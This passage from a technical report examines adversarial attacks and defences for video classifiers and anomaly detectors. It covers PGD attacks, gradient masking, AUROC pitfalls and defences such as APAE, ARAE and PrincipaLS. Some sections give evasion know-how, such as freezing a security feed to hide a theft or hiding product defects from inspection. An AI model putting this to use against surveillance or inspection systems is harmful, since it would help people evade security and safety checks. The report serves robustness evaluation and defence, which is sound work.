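Here $c_{i,a}$ is 1 if the model still classifies video $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one attack fools a model only on the first of two videos, and another only on the second. Robust accuracy is 50% under either attack, but an attacker who can try both fools the model on both videos, so the worst-case figure is 0%. If 100 attacks each fool the model on a different one of 100 videos, accuracy is 99% under each attack, but the worst-case figure is still 0%.

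This measure needs no extra attacks if the testers kept the result for each video, as VCR-Bench does. It assumes that the attacker can try several attacks before choosing one. It can also understate the robustness of a randomised defence. A classifier that fails at random 20% of the time will fail at least once in ten tries on 89% of videos. For randomised models, Goodfellow suggests averaging each attack's results over repeated runs before choosing the best attack.

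### How much 100 videos can show

Even a perfect attack gives an uncertain figure when the sample is small. For a robust accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ videos under one attack, the approximate 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.25$ and $n = 100$, this is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{100}} = 1.96 \times 0.0433 \approx 0.085$$

The margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points, so a measured 25% is compatible with a true value from 16.5% to 33.5%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,800 videos.

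The formula is unreliable when robust accuracy is near zero. If a model gets all 100 videos wrong, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, but a model with a true robust accuracy of 3% would get all 100 wrong about 5% of the time.

Comparing two models on the same videos is more precise, because only the videos where they disagree affect the difference. Suppose model A alone is correct on 20 of 100 videos and model B alone on 8. Model A leads by 12 points, with a margin of

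$$\frac{1.96\sqrt{20 + 8 - 12^2/100}}{100} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10 points. Nine of the 19 models in VCR-Bench have average robust accuracies between 25.4% and 28.6%, so their order tells a buyer very little. Averaging over several attacks doesn't solve the problem, because the attacks use largely the same videos.

### Gradient masking

PGD works only if following the gradient raises the loss. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker, although adversarial examples still exist within the budget.

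Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A value of 100 becomes 96, and a tiny change to it still gives 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't update the value. But an attacker can change the result to 112 by raising the value only 5 levels, to 105.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three causes, with a way around each:

- **Operations without a usable gradient**, such as rounding. The attacker can use BPDA, the shortcut tried against VideoPure.
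- **Randomness.** The attacker can use EOT, as in the tests of frame shuffling.
- **Long chains of computation**, as in purifiers that run a network many times, where the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. The attacker can write the input as $x = h(z)$, with $h$ chosen so that the purifier leaves $h(z)$ unchanged, and then search over $z$.

The paper examined nine defences from one 2018 conference whose papers reported white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

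Some results are warning signs that an attack isn't working properly. A one-step attack shouldn't beat one with many steps, an attack without the model's weights shouldn't beat one that uses them, and random search shouldn't find adversarial examples that PGD misses. A larger perturbation budget should make the attack more successful, and an unlimited one should reduce accuracy to zero, since the attacker could replace the whole video. In the BPDA tests of VideoPure, for example, a larger budget did not lower accuracy.

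Passing all these checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, especially for defences that add random noise to the network.

An adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the defence being tested, is a more direct test. Tramèr and colleagues found that many people who proposed a defence had tested it with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adjusting the attack. Their own attacks included as much of the defence as possible, whereas the attack in Kinfu and Vidal's test left out the generator. They also looked for a loss that reliably rises as the attack gets closer to success. When the gradient was poor, they sometimes switched to an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

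Some defences try to detect adversarial inputs, but an attacker can alter an input so that it produces nearly the same internal features as a real input from another class. The detector then has little basis for telling the two apart.

No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A benchmark with fixed attacks, such as VCR-Bench, can therefore show that a new defence is weak but can't establish that it is strong.

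### Measuring visibility in a moving video

VCR-Bench reports several measures of how much an attack changes the picture. The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change to a value. PSNR expresses the same error on a logarithmic scale, where higher means closer to the original:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

SSIM compares local structure in the two pictures, and LPIPS compares their features inside a neural network.

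Measures that compare one frame at a time can miss flicker. Suppose one attack brightens every frame by 4 levels, and another alternately brightens and darkens frames by 4 levels. Both have an MSE of 16 and a PSNR of 36.1 decibels, provided no values go past black or white. A viewer is unlikely to notice the first attack, which makes the whole video slightly brighter, but the second makes the video flicker, even though each frame looks normal as a still picture.

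Pony and colleagues therefore report both the thickness and the roughness of their flicker. Here, thickness is the plain average of the absolute change, and roughness is the plain average of how much that change differs between neighbouring frames. In this example, both attacks have a thickness of 4 levels, but roughness is 0 for the steady change and 8 levels for the flicker.

In the juggling video, the thicker flicker was less noticeable than the thinner one. Its roughness was 2.20% of the pixel range, compared with 4.84% for the thinner one. This suggests that roughness can affect how noticeable a flicker is more than thickness does, but it is one example, chosen because it was hard to attack. The strongest universal flicker against I3D had an average thickness of 15.5% of the pixel range, or about 40 levels. The version that works from any starting point had a thickness of 18.0% and fooled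 I3D less often, on 83.1% of videos.

Labels such as "low perceptibility" also need checking. Armory's three levels come from changing the weight of a penalty in the attack, which doesn't measure what people notice. A viewing test like the one in *Just One Moment* is more informative, especially if researchers report results for moving videos and still frames separately.

### Natural corruption is a different test

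Some robustness scores don't involve an attacker. Schiappa and colleagues, for example, tested six video classifiers on 18 kinds of perturbation at five strengths each. The perturbations included noise, blur, compression, camera movement, and frames that were frozen or out of order.

They report two scores. If clean accuracy is $A_c$ and accuracy on the altered videos is $A_p$, both in percent, then

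$$\gamma_a = 1 - \frac{A_c - A_p}{100}, \qquad \gamma_r = 1 - \frac{A_c - A_p}{A_c} = \frac{A_p}{A_c}$$

The absolute score $\gamma_a$ can make a poor classifier look robust. If accuracy falls from 10% to 0%, $\gamma_a$ is 0.9 although the model now gets everything wrong. The relative score $\gamma_r$ is 0, which is more informative.

On Kinetics-400, MViT, a transformer, had a relative score of 0.91 under noise, compared with 0.53 for the convolutional SlowFast. All six models scored between 0.93 and 0.97 under changes to the order or timing of the frames. On SSv2, a dataset of people handling objects, SlowFast scored only 0.48 under these changes. Some of those errors may not be real failures, because a reversed video of someone folding a cloth shows someone unfolding it.

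These scores are weak evidence of robustness to attack. TimeSformer kept 88% of its accuracy on average under the Kinetics perturbations but only 34% under the attacks in VCR-Bench. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

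Corruption tests are still useful for systems that nobody is likely to attack. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* introduces two other corruption datasets, Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C. Schiappa and colleagues also collected 4,708 real clips with unusual lighting, viewpoints and other variations. CRCV's *Advancing Robustness in Visual Perception New Benchmarks* (2025) lists further datasets in which objects partly block the view.

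### A short checklist

1. Find the clean accuracy, the number of videos, and whether the testers excluded videos that the model first got wrong.
2. Check that the attack covered all the clips used in the final test.
3. Convert the budget to levels out of 255, and note how many frames and how much of each frame the attacker could alter.
4. Look for a tuned step size and a test with more steps.
5. Ask for the worst result on each video, with a 95% margin.
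6. If there is a defence, confirm that the attack took it into account and that accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows.
7. Save and compress the altered videos, test them again, and watch them at normal speed.
8. Don't accept a natural-corruption score as evidence of robustness to attack.

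## Attacking a novelty detector and measuring the damage

PGD can attack a novelty detector with only a small change to its loss. The damage is harder to judge than for a video classifier, because AUROC depends on which inputs the attacker altered and does not account for the operator's threshold.

### The attack on reconstruction error

Lo and colleagues attack an autoencoder, whose novelty score is the error it makes when it rebuilds an input. They replace PGD's classification loss with that error and give it a sign:

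$$L(\hat X, X, y) = y\,\lVert \hat X - X\rVert_2, \qquad \hat X = \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(X))$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a normal input and −1 for an anomalous one. PGD always increases the loss, so it raises the error on normal inputs and lowers it on anomalous ones. The attacker therefore has to know which inputs are normal.

The table gives the undefended autoencoder's AUROC, averaged over classes or categories where a dataset has them. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, and the transfer attack uses perturbations crafted against a different detector. The budget applies to every column except the border attack, which changes only a one-pixel-wide border around the image but by much larger amounts (up to 160 levels on MNIST and 20 on MVTec-AD).

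| Dataset | Budget | Clean | One step | PGD | Border | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 25/255 | 0.964 | 0.350 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.790 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16/255 | 0.892 | 0.469 | 0.088 | 0.112 | 0.562 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.550 | 0.186 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.227 |
| MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.032 | 0.061 | 0.595 |
| ShanghaiTech | 8/255 | 0.523 | 0.204 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.220 |

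The border attack works even though it leaves the object untouched. A likely reason is that the score sums errors over all the pixels, so a border that the decoder can't reconstruct raises the score by itself.

Other detectors did little better. Lo and colleagues attacked seven designs with PGD, and the detectors' AUROC on MNIST ranged from 0.051 to 0.295.

The results behind these averages vary widely by class. Nearly all of the 0.051 on MNIST comes from the detector trained on the digit 1, which kept an AUROC of 0.463. The other nine detectors averaged about 0.005. After adversarial training the mean rose to 0.357, but the detector for 8s scored 0.033 and the one for 1s scored 0.959. The detector for 1s may be harder to attack because its decoder has learned only single strokes and can't draw the curves of other digits, whatever the attacker does.

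### Choosing the right error to attack

The attack measures reconstruction error against the altered input, because the detector does the same and never has the original. Suppose an attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 108 and the decoder outputs 101. The detector computes an error of 7, but an attack that used the original would compute 1 and might discard a useful change.

Lo and colleagues tested this variant and several others:

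| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.964 | 0.961 | 0.550 | 0.546 |
| Normal and anomalous inputs | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.034 | 0.145 |
| Normal inputs only | 0.167 | 0.745 | 0.111 | 0.309 |
| Anomalous inputs only | 0.939 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.328 |
| Both, error measured against the original | 0.106 | 0.863 | 0.070 | 0.403 |
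| Both, aimed at the encoder's output | 0.773 | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.448 |

Measuring the error against the original makes little difference for the undefended MNIST detector, but it raises the AUROC of the adversarially trained one from 0.357 to 0.863. A tester who measured the error only this way would conclude that adversarial training had nearly solved the problem.

The attack on the encoder's output is even weaker, probably because its objective gives the attacker no reason to alter anomalous inputs. The attack maximises $y\,\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(X^t) - \mathrm{Enc}(X)\rVert_2$, the signed distance between the codes of the altered and original inputs. For an anomalous input, $y = -1$, so the maximum is zero, which the attacker reaches by leaving the input unchanged.

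### Why attacking one side misleads

AUROC compares pairs of one anomalous and one normal input. If an attack raises the normal score $n$ by $\Delta_n$ and lowers the anomalous score $a$ by $\Delta_a$, the pair stays in the right order only if

$$a - n > \Delta_n + \Delta_a$$

In the earlier example, with normal scores of 1, 2 and 3 and anomalous scores of 4, 5 and 6, the nine pairs have these gaps:

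| Gap between the scores | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Moving either group by 2 towards the other reverses one pair and ties two, which lowers AUROC from 1.0 to 0.78. Moving both groups by 2 reduces every gap by 4 and lowers AUROC to 0.22, a drop larger than those from the two one-sided attacks combined.

The adversarially trained MNIST detector behaves the same way. Attacking only normal inputs lowers its AUROC by 0.216, and attacking only anomalous inputs lowers it by 0.208. Attacking both lowers it by 0.604, much more than the sum of the two separate drops.

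The choice of which inputs to attack can also change which detector scores higher. When only anomalous inputs are attacked, the undefended MNIST detector scores 0.939 and the adversarially trained one 0.753, so adversarial training appears to do harm. When both normal and anomalous inputs are attacked, the adversarially trained detector scores 0.357 and the undefended one 0.051.

### Which error is easier to cause

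For the undefended autoencoder on MNIST, false alarms are much easier to cause than missed anomalies. An attacker can raise the reconstruction error by adding almost anything the decoder can't reproduce. The attacker can lower the error for a 3 only by finding a small change that makes a decoder trained on 8s reproduce a 3 accurately.

Other scores can have the opposite weakness. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) studied open-set recognition, in which a classifier labels images of the classes it was trained on and flags everything else as novel. They trained their classifier on 20 classes from TinyImageNet and used 180 others as novel classes. The familiarity score was the highest of the classifier's class scores, and a low value marked an image as novel.

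An attacker can make a novel image look familiar by raising just one class score, but must keep all 20 scores low to make a familiar image look novel. With ε = 0.07 (about 18 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1), multi-step attacks lowered AUROC from 0.83 to 0.01 when they altered only the novel images, and to 0.06 when they altered only the familiar ones. The difference was larger for one-step attacks, which lowered AUROC to 0.12 on novel images and 0.34 on familiar ones, although the attack on familiar images had a smaller budget.

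Attacks on this classifier therefore cause missed anomalies more easily than false alarms, while the reverse is true of the autoencoder. A tester can't assume that the type of error that is easier to cause in one detector will also be easier to cause in another.

### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

At an AUROC of 0.05, the detector ranks about 95% of pairs of normal and novel samples in the wrong order. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.95 on the attacked inputs, but it would ruin the detector on unattacked ones, and an attacker who learned of the reversal would reverse the attack too.

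A detector that gives every input the same score is useless, but its AUROC is exactly 0.5, since ties count as half. No attack can lower this, because the output doesn't depend on the input. On CIFAR-10, it would have a higher AUROC than every detector that Lo and colleagues tested under the full PGD attack, with or without a defence, since all of them scored below 0.26. On clean images, its AUROC would be only 0.05 lower than that of their undefended autoencoder.

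A rise in AUROC under attack from 0.03 to 0.25 shows that a defence makes the score harder to move, but a detector at 0.25 still gets most attacked pairs wrong. Papers should always report AUROC under attack next to clean AUROC, and a defence should beat 0.5 on attacked inputs before anyone relies on it against this attacker.

### The missing threshold

An operator chooses a threshold before any attack, and it stays fixed during the attack. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when the detector fails completely at that threshold. If an attack raises every score in the earlier example by 3, the normal inputs score 4, 5 and 6 and the anomalous ones 7, 8 and 9. AUROC is still 1.0, but with a threshold of 3.5, every normal input now causes a false alarm.

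Enevoldsen and colleagues found something close to this in an experiment that made every image look more familiar, without using knowledge of which images were novel. AUROC changed fairly little because the familiarity scores of known and novel images rose together. But the attack could push the median familiarity of novel images above the 99th percentile of the original scores. With almost any threshold chosen on clean images, the classifier would then have accepted more than half of the novel images as familiar.

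Some papers report errors at a threshold. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) covers classifiers that should recognise inputs unlike their training data. It gives the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. For the best detector on CIFAR-10, an attack with a budget of only 1/255 raised that rate from 4.17% to 99.02%. Lo and colleagues report that the same rate rose from 22.9% to 91.2% for their adversarially trained MNIST detector.

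This measure is easier to interpret than AUROC, but testers usually choose the threshold using the scores they are evaluating. If those scores come from attacked inputs, an operator could not have chosen the threshold in advance. It would be better to set the threshold on clean normal inputs, for example so that 5% of them cause a false alarm. The tester would then report the false alarm rate on attacked normal inputs and the miss rate on attacked anomalous ones. Setting the threshold this way requires no anomalies, so it suits one-class detection.

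### Whether an attacker would want both errors

Most attackers would want only one of the two errors. A supplier shipping defective parts has no reason to alter the good ones, and someone trying to stop a production line with false alarms doesn't care about real defects. The two-sided attack requires an attacker who controls every input, knows the correct answer for each, and benefits from both errors. Someone who took over a camera feed might come close by causing false alarms for weeks until the guards stopped responding, then hiding a theft.

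The two-sided result is still useful as a worst case. If the attacks are strong, a detector that keeps a high AUROC when they perturb both groups will also keep it when they perturb only one. The reverse doesn't hold, as the MNIST results show.

Once a tester has clean and attacked scores for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, they can calculate the one-sided and two-sided results without running another attack. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports all of these results for out-of-distribution detectors, with separate AUROC columns for clean data, attacks on familiar inputs, attacks on unfamiliar inputs and attacks on both. The attacks all use a perturbation limit of 8/255.

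### Weak detectors and very small images

The autoencoder that Lo and colleagues attacked performed poorly on three of the five datasets even without an attack. Its clean AUROC was 0.667 on MVTec-AD, 0.550 on CIFAR-10 and 0.523 on ShanghaiTech. Lowering the ShanghaiTech AUROC from 0.523 to 0.034 shows that an attacker can control the novelty score, but not that the attack broke a working detector, since this one was already too inaccurate to use.

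Some detectors performed below chance even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector trained on cars had an AUROC of 0.311 and the one trained on trucks 0.351. On MVTec-AD, the detector for screws had an AUROC of 0.332, so it scored a good screw as more anomalous than a defective one in two thirds of pairs. This may be because reconstruction error depends on how much detail a picture contains as well as on whether its content is familiar. A detector trained on cars might reconstruct an airplane against a clear sky more accurately than it reconstructs a car.

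Shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels probably contributed. If a photograph is 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, each pixel of the small version averages a 32 × 32 block of the original. A scratch 3 pixels wide across that block, 100 levels darker than its surroundings, lowers the average by only about 9 levels.

Shrinking the image removes detail that the detector needs to find defects, and it doesn't protect against attack. The attacker can change a pixel in the shrunken image by 2 levels by changing every original pixel in its block by 2 levels, which stays within the same budget.

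Later tests used larger images and better detectors. *RODEO* (2025) evaluates novelty detectors on several higher-resolution datasets, including brain scans as well as MVTec-AD. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked a detector that works on images 448 pixels across, using only four normal reference images for each kind of object. The budget was 8/255:

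| Dataset | Clean AUROC | AUROC under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MVTec-AD | 0.975 | 0.258 |
| VisA | 0.912 | 0.249 |
| MPDD | 0.787 | 0.321 |

All three datasets show industrial products. The fall from 0.975 to 0.258 is much better evidence of a practical weakness than the fall from 0.667 to 0.032, even though it ends at a higher figure.

### Scores based on nearest neighbours

The detector in Khan and Krawczyk's test has no decoder. It cuts an image into 1,024 patches and uses DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, to turn each patch into a list of 384 features. It then measures the distance from each patch to the most similar patch in the reference images:

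$$d(p) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{M}} \bigl(1 - \cos(p, r)\bigr)$$

Here $p$ holds the features of a test patch and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of reference patches. The image's novelty score is the mean of the largest 1% of these distances, which come from about ten patches.

The formula makes PGD awkward to use. At each step, the gradient points towards or away from only the nearest reference patch in $\mathcal{M}$. A small change to the image can make a different patch the nearest, which changes the gradient. Khan and Krawczyk consider this signal too noisy for an ordinary gradient attack. A tester who ran one anyway could mistake gradient masking for robustness.

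They got around the problem by training a small network to predict each patch's distance from its features, using 50 normal images that the detector didn't have. The network is smooth enough for PGD to follow, and the rank correlation between its predictions and the true distances was above 0.85 for every kind of object. The attack then maximises

$$\text{mean predicted distance of normal patches} - \text{mean predicted distance of defective patches}$$

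For this the attacker needs a map of where the defect is.

The AUROC of 0.258 may understate what an attacker could do. This objective raises the distances of normal patches even in a defective image, and the image's score is the average of its largest distances, so hiding a scratch while making the rest of the part look strange could still leave the score high. An attacker who wanted the part to pass inspection would lower the distance of every patch. The objective is better suited to spoiling the map that shows where the defect is. On MVTec-AD, it reduced a measure of how well the map covers each defect from 92.4% to 11.3%.

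The small network also learned only from normal images, so its predictions may be less accurate on defective patches, the ones an attacker needs to change to hide a defect.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) points out another reason detectors can give poor gradients. An unfamiliar input can leave every unit in some layer of the network inactive, which makes the gradient exactly zero. PGD then can't take a useful step, so testers should start the attack from several points. This problem mostly affects attacks on anomalous inputs, so it could lead testers to underestimate how easily an attack can make the detector miss an anomaly.

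### Attacks on video anomaly detectors

A video anomaly detector scores each frame and should raise an alarm during an unusual event. In the ShanghaiTech test by Lo and colleagues, the autoencoder processed each frame as a separate small image, so the result is weak evidence about detectors that use motion.

In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) attacked seven much stronger detectors. Unlike one-class detectors, these also train on videos that contain anomalies, with a label for the whole video but not for each frame. The attack raises the scores of normal frames and lowers those of anomalous frames. On ShanghaiTech, it reduced AUROC from 0.939–0.981 to 0.006–0.112.

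The budget was 0.5/255, or half a level of pixel intensity, so the rounding in an ordinary video file would either undo a change or double it. The attack as tested therefore needs access to the frames in the computer's memory. An attacker who could write to the file would use a larger budget, so this requirement is more a limit of the experiment than a protection for the operator.

The high clean scores also depend on which test videos are counted. When Nafez and colleagues counted only those that contain an anomaly, clean AUROC on ShanghaiTech fell to between 0.635 and 0.702. These detectors are good at telling unusual videos from ordinary ones but fairly poor at finding the unusual frames within a video.

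The same paper shows how a badly chosen target can weaken an attack. Many of these detectors train on the highest frame score in a video, and a tester might naturally attack that number. The gradient then reaches only the highest-scoring frame:

$$\nabla_x\, \ell\bigl(\max_i f(x_i),\, y\bigr) = \ell'\,\nabla_x f(x_j), \qquad j = \arg\max_i f(x_i)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the score of frame $i$, $\ell$ is the loss and $\ell'$ its derivative. With a budget of 2/255 and only the videos that contain anomalies, the two kinds of attack gave these results on three surveillance and traffic datasets:

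| Target of the attack | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score in the video | 0.454 | 0.512 | 0.486 |
| Score of every frame | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

Nafez and colleagues conclude that attacking the video's overall score is ineffective. That is right if the aim is to reverse the ranking of the frames, but AUROC may not reveal whether an attack has evaded detection. Suppose the anomalous frames score 0.9 and 0.8 and the normal ones 0.2 and 0.1. An attack on the maximum lowers the 0.9, then the 0.8, and can continue until all the scores are close to 0.1. It never raises a normal frame's score, so AUROC ends up near 0.5 instead of 0. The attacker would still evade detection, since no frame would set off the alarm. Only a test with a fixed threshold could show whether the attack achieved this.

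### Disrupting the camera feed

An attacker may not need to change any pixel values. Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, interfered with a security camera's wireless connection. The video slowed down, froze, and then played too fast until it caught up, and sometimes its resolution also dropped. They claim this is the first attack on video anomaly detection.

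They then imitated these effects in two standard datasets and tested three detectors. With a disruption of 500 frames, or about 17 seconds, frame-level AUROC fell as follows:

| Detector | Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FFPN | 0.85 to 0.684 | 0.728 to 0.55 |
| MNAD | 0.885 to 0.74 | not tested |
| MOVAD | 0.887 to 0.77 | not tested |

Trained versions of MNAD and MOVAD for ShanghaiTech weren't publicly available, so the result there rests on one model.

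FFPN and MNAD predict the next frame and treat a large prediction error as a sign of an anomaly. When the video speeds up, people move further between frames than the model predicts, the error grows, and the detector raises false alarms. When the video freezes, the next frame is the same as the last one and the error stays small. Mumcu and colleagues placed a long freeze over the anomalous part of one Avenue video, and the detector's score no longer changed in response to the event.

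Unlike an adversarial example, a freeze keeps the pictures of the burglary from reaching the detector, so robustness training could not help it find them. An ordinary network fault would have the same effect. A check outside the model could catch the freeze, because a real camera's frames contain sensor noise. A run of identical frames is therefore easy to detect and could trigger a separate alarm. Telling an attack from a bad connection is harder, and Mumcu and colleagues expect attackers to exploit that by keeping the disruption mild.

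They also tested a subtler change, which assumes the attacker can edit the feed. Repeating one frame in every ten lowered MNAD's AUROC on Avenue from 0.885 to 0.831, and repeating two lowered it to 0.819. These drops are small, but the score dipped often enough that the system might raise false alarms constantly, so here too AUROC is a poor measure of what the guards would experience.

### Open-set action recognition

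Open-set action recognition combines the report's two tasks. A model labels the actions it knows in a video and flags any it wasn't trained on. There seems to be no published attack on such a model, but this is based on a narrow search of preprints, and one may well exist elsewhere. The word "adversarial" can have another meaning in this field. In *SOAR* (2023), for example, it describes parts of a training method that discourages the model from relying on the background, and no attacker is involved.

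The closest evidence comes from photographs. In an example from *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (2020), an attack reduced a classifier's accuracy on known classes from 96.0% to 31.8% and its AUROC for detecting unknown classes from 0.812 to 0.515. Enevoldsen and colleagues' attack on the highest class score would need no new theory for video, because video classifiers also output class scores.

*SOAR* also suggests that such a model might be weakest in how it handles the background. Existing methods tend to flag a known action as unknown in an unfamiliar place and to accept an unknown action in a familiar one. Altering only the background might therefore be an effective attack. A first experiment could compare it with an attack on the whole clip, with the same limit on how much each pixel value can change. It could report missed unknown actions and false alarms separately, using a threshold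 set on clean videos.

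## Defending a novelty detector with normal data alone

A one-class training set contains no anomalies, so adversarial training can attack only normal examples. Several defences try to compensate by changing how the detector reconstructs its input. The most developed, PrincipaLS, makes the reconstructions of anomalies look normal, which keeps their reconstruction error high even under attack.

### Adversarial training on one class

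Lo and colleagues adversarially train an autoencoder to reduce its reconstruction error on normal images, but this does nothing to keep the error high on an attacked anomaly. A network that copied every input exactly would have zero training loss and detect nothing. Only the autoencoder's short internal code prevents such copying.

On MNIST, adversarial training made the detector more vulnerable to attacks that altered only anomalous images. Lo and colleagues think the detector had overfitted to attacked normal images. When they trained a detector to treat both 0s and 2s as normal, adversarial training gave it almost no protection, even against attacks that altered both normal and anomalous images. Its AUROC under PGD was 0.052 with adversarial training and 0.051 without.

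Adversarial training doesn't reliably help more accurate detectors either. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) tested two of them on BTAD, a set of images of three industrial products, with perturbations limited to 2/255. Adversarial training raised AUROC under attack from 0.152 to 0.264 for CFA but lowered it from 0.117 to 0.049 for FastFlow. *RODEO* also attributes the weakness of adversarial training in outlier detection to the lack of anomalies in the training data.

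### APAE: searching for a better reconstruction

In *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) considered adversarial training inapplicable because anomalies appear only at test time. Their data were sensor readings from a testbed of computer-controlled equipment, and the anomalies were physical attacks on it that an adversary would want to disguise as normal operation.

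Their defence, the approximate projection autoencoder (APAE), starts from a geometric argument. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of all outputs the autoencoder can produce, and let $f(x)$ be the point in $\mathcal{M}$ closest to $x$. The novelty score $\mathrm{err}(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to $f(x)$. If an attacker moves $x$ to $y$, a distance of at most ε, then

$$\mathrm{err}(x) \le \lVert x - f(y)\rVert \le \lVert x-y\rVert + \lVert y-f(y)\rVert \le \varepsilon + \mathrm{err}(y)$$

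The first step holds because no point in $\mathcal{M}$ is closer to $x$ than $f(x)$, and the second follows from the triangle inequality. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the same limit in the other direction, so the attacker can change the score by at most ε. An ordinary autoencoder has no such limit, because a small change to the input can produce a very different code.

Here ε is the total distance an image can move, and a limit on the change to each pixel allows a much larger distance. In a 32 × 32 greyscale image, changing all 1,024 values by 25/255 moves the image a distance of 3.1. An attacker who raises the scores of normal images and lowers those of anomalous ones could therefore close a gap of up to 6.3, so even an exact projection might not separate the two groups.

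For a deep autoencoder, $\mathcal{M}$ is too complex to find the closest point exactly. APAE approximates it by starting from the encoder's code $z$ and improving the code by gradient descent:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \alpha\,\nabla_z \lVert x - \mathrm{Dec}(z_t)\rVert^2$$

If the attack has caused the encoder to produce a poor code, this search may find one that reconstructs the input better. But the search can also stop at a local optimum, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

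APAE also weights the features by dividing each sensor's error by that sensor's median error plus a small constant. If one sensor has a median error of 0.5 and another 0.01, an error of 0.1 counts as about 0.2 for the first and 10 for the second. This stops sensors that are always hard to reconstruct from dominating the score, but it doesn't necessarily add robustness by itself.

Goodge and colleagues altered only anomalous points in their tests. When Lo and colleagues altered both normal and anomalous points on MNIST, APAE had an AUROC of 0.104, compared with 0.357 for adversarial training. The search also made detection 78% slower. However, MNIST is very different from the sensor data that APAE was designed for.

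### ARAE: attacking the code

In *ARAE*, Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020) mainly wanted to improve detection on clean images. An autoencoder trained on 8s can sometimes reconstruct a 1 perfectly, because it has learned general strokes as well as the features specific to an 8. They expected features that survive adversarial changes to be more specific to the normal class.

For each training image $X$, ARAE uses PGD to find a small change δ that moves the encoder's output as far as possible. It then trains the autoencoder to lower

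$$\lVert X - \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(X+\delta))\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(X+\delta)-\mathrm{Enc}(X)\rVert^2$$

with γ = 0.1. The first term rewards restoring the clean image from the attacked one, and the second keeps the two codes close together. The encoder could shrink the second term by giving all inputs nearly the same code, but the decoder would then be unable to restore the images and the first term would grow. Training settles on a fairly compact set of codes. The code for an anomaly then lies close to normal ones, and the decoder tends to draw a normal image from it.

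On clean MNIST images, ARAE had a mean AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.959 for the same network trained with random noise. (Its mean of 0.717 on CIFAR-10 leaves out five of the ten classes because their AUROC was below 0.6.)

Salehi and colleagues tested robustness on a single class, the digit 8, and altered only the normal images. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, or about 25 levels, ARAE kept an AUROC of 0.76, while a rival detector fell to 0.17. When Lo and colleagues altered both normal and anomalous images with almost the same limit, ARAE's AUROC averaged only 0.133 over the ten digits. They rebuilt ARAE on their own standard network, so their version may not match the original exactly.

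The two groups also disagree about which attack to train against. Salehi and colleagues call the attack on the code stronger because training against it gave better clean detection (0.975) than training against an attack on reconstruction error (0.964). Lo and colleagues measured how much each attack lowered AUROC and found the attack on the code much weaker. Both findings can be true, but Lo and colleagues' matters more for robustness.

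### PrincipaLS: reducing the code to eight numbers

PrincipaLS, short for "principal latent space", limits the information that reaches the decoder. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, so that a few numbers can represent many.

The encoder that Lo and colleagues use turns a 32 × 32 image into a 4 × 4 grid with 512 values at each position, or 8,192 values in total. PrincipaLS processes them as follows:

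1. At each position, it subtracts a learned mean $\mu$ from the 512 values $z$ and measures how far the result extends along one learned direction $u$, giving $a = (z-\mu)\cdot u$. This leaves 16 numbers, one per position.
2. It describes those 16 numbers as a learned mean grid plus a mixture of eight learned grids, called principal maps. Only the eight mixing weights remain.
3. It rebuilds the 16 numbers from the eight weights, then fills each position with the 512 values $\mu + a u$.
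4. The decoder draws an image from the result, and the detector compares that image with the input.

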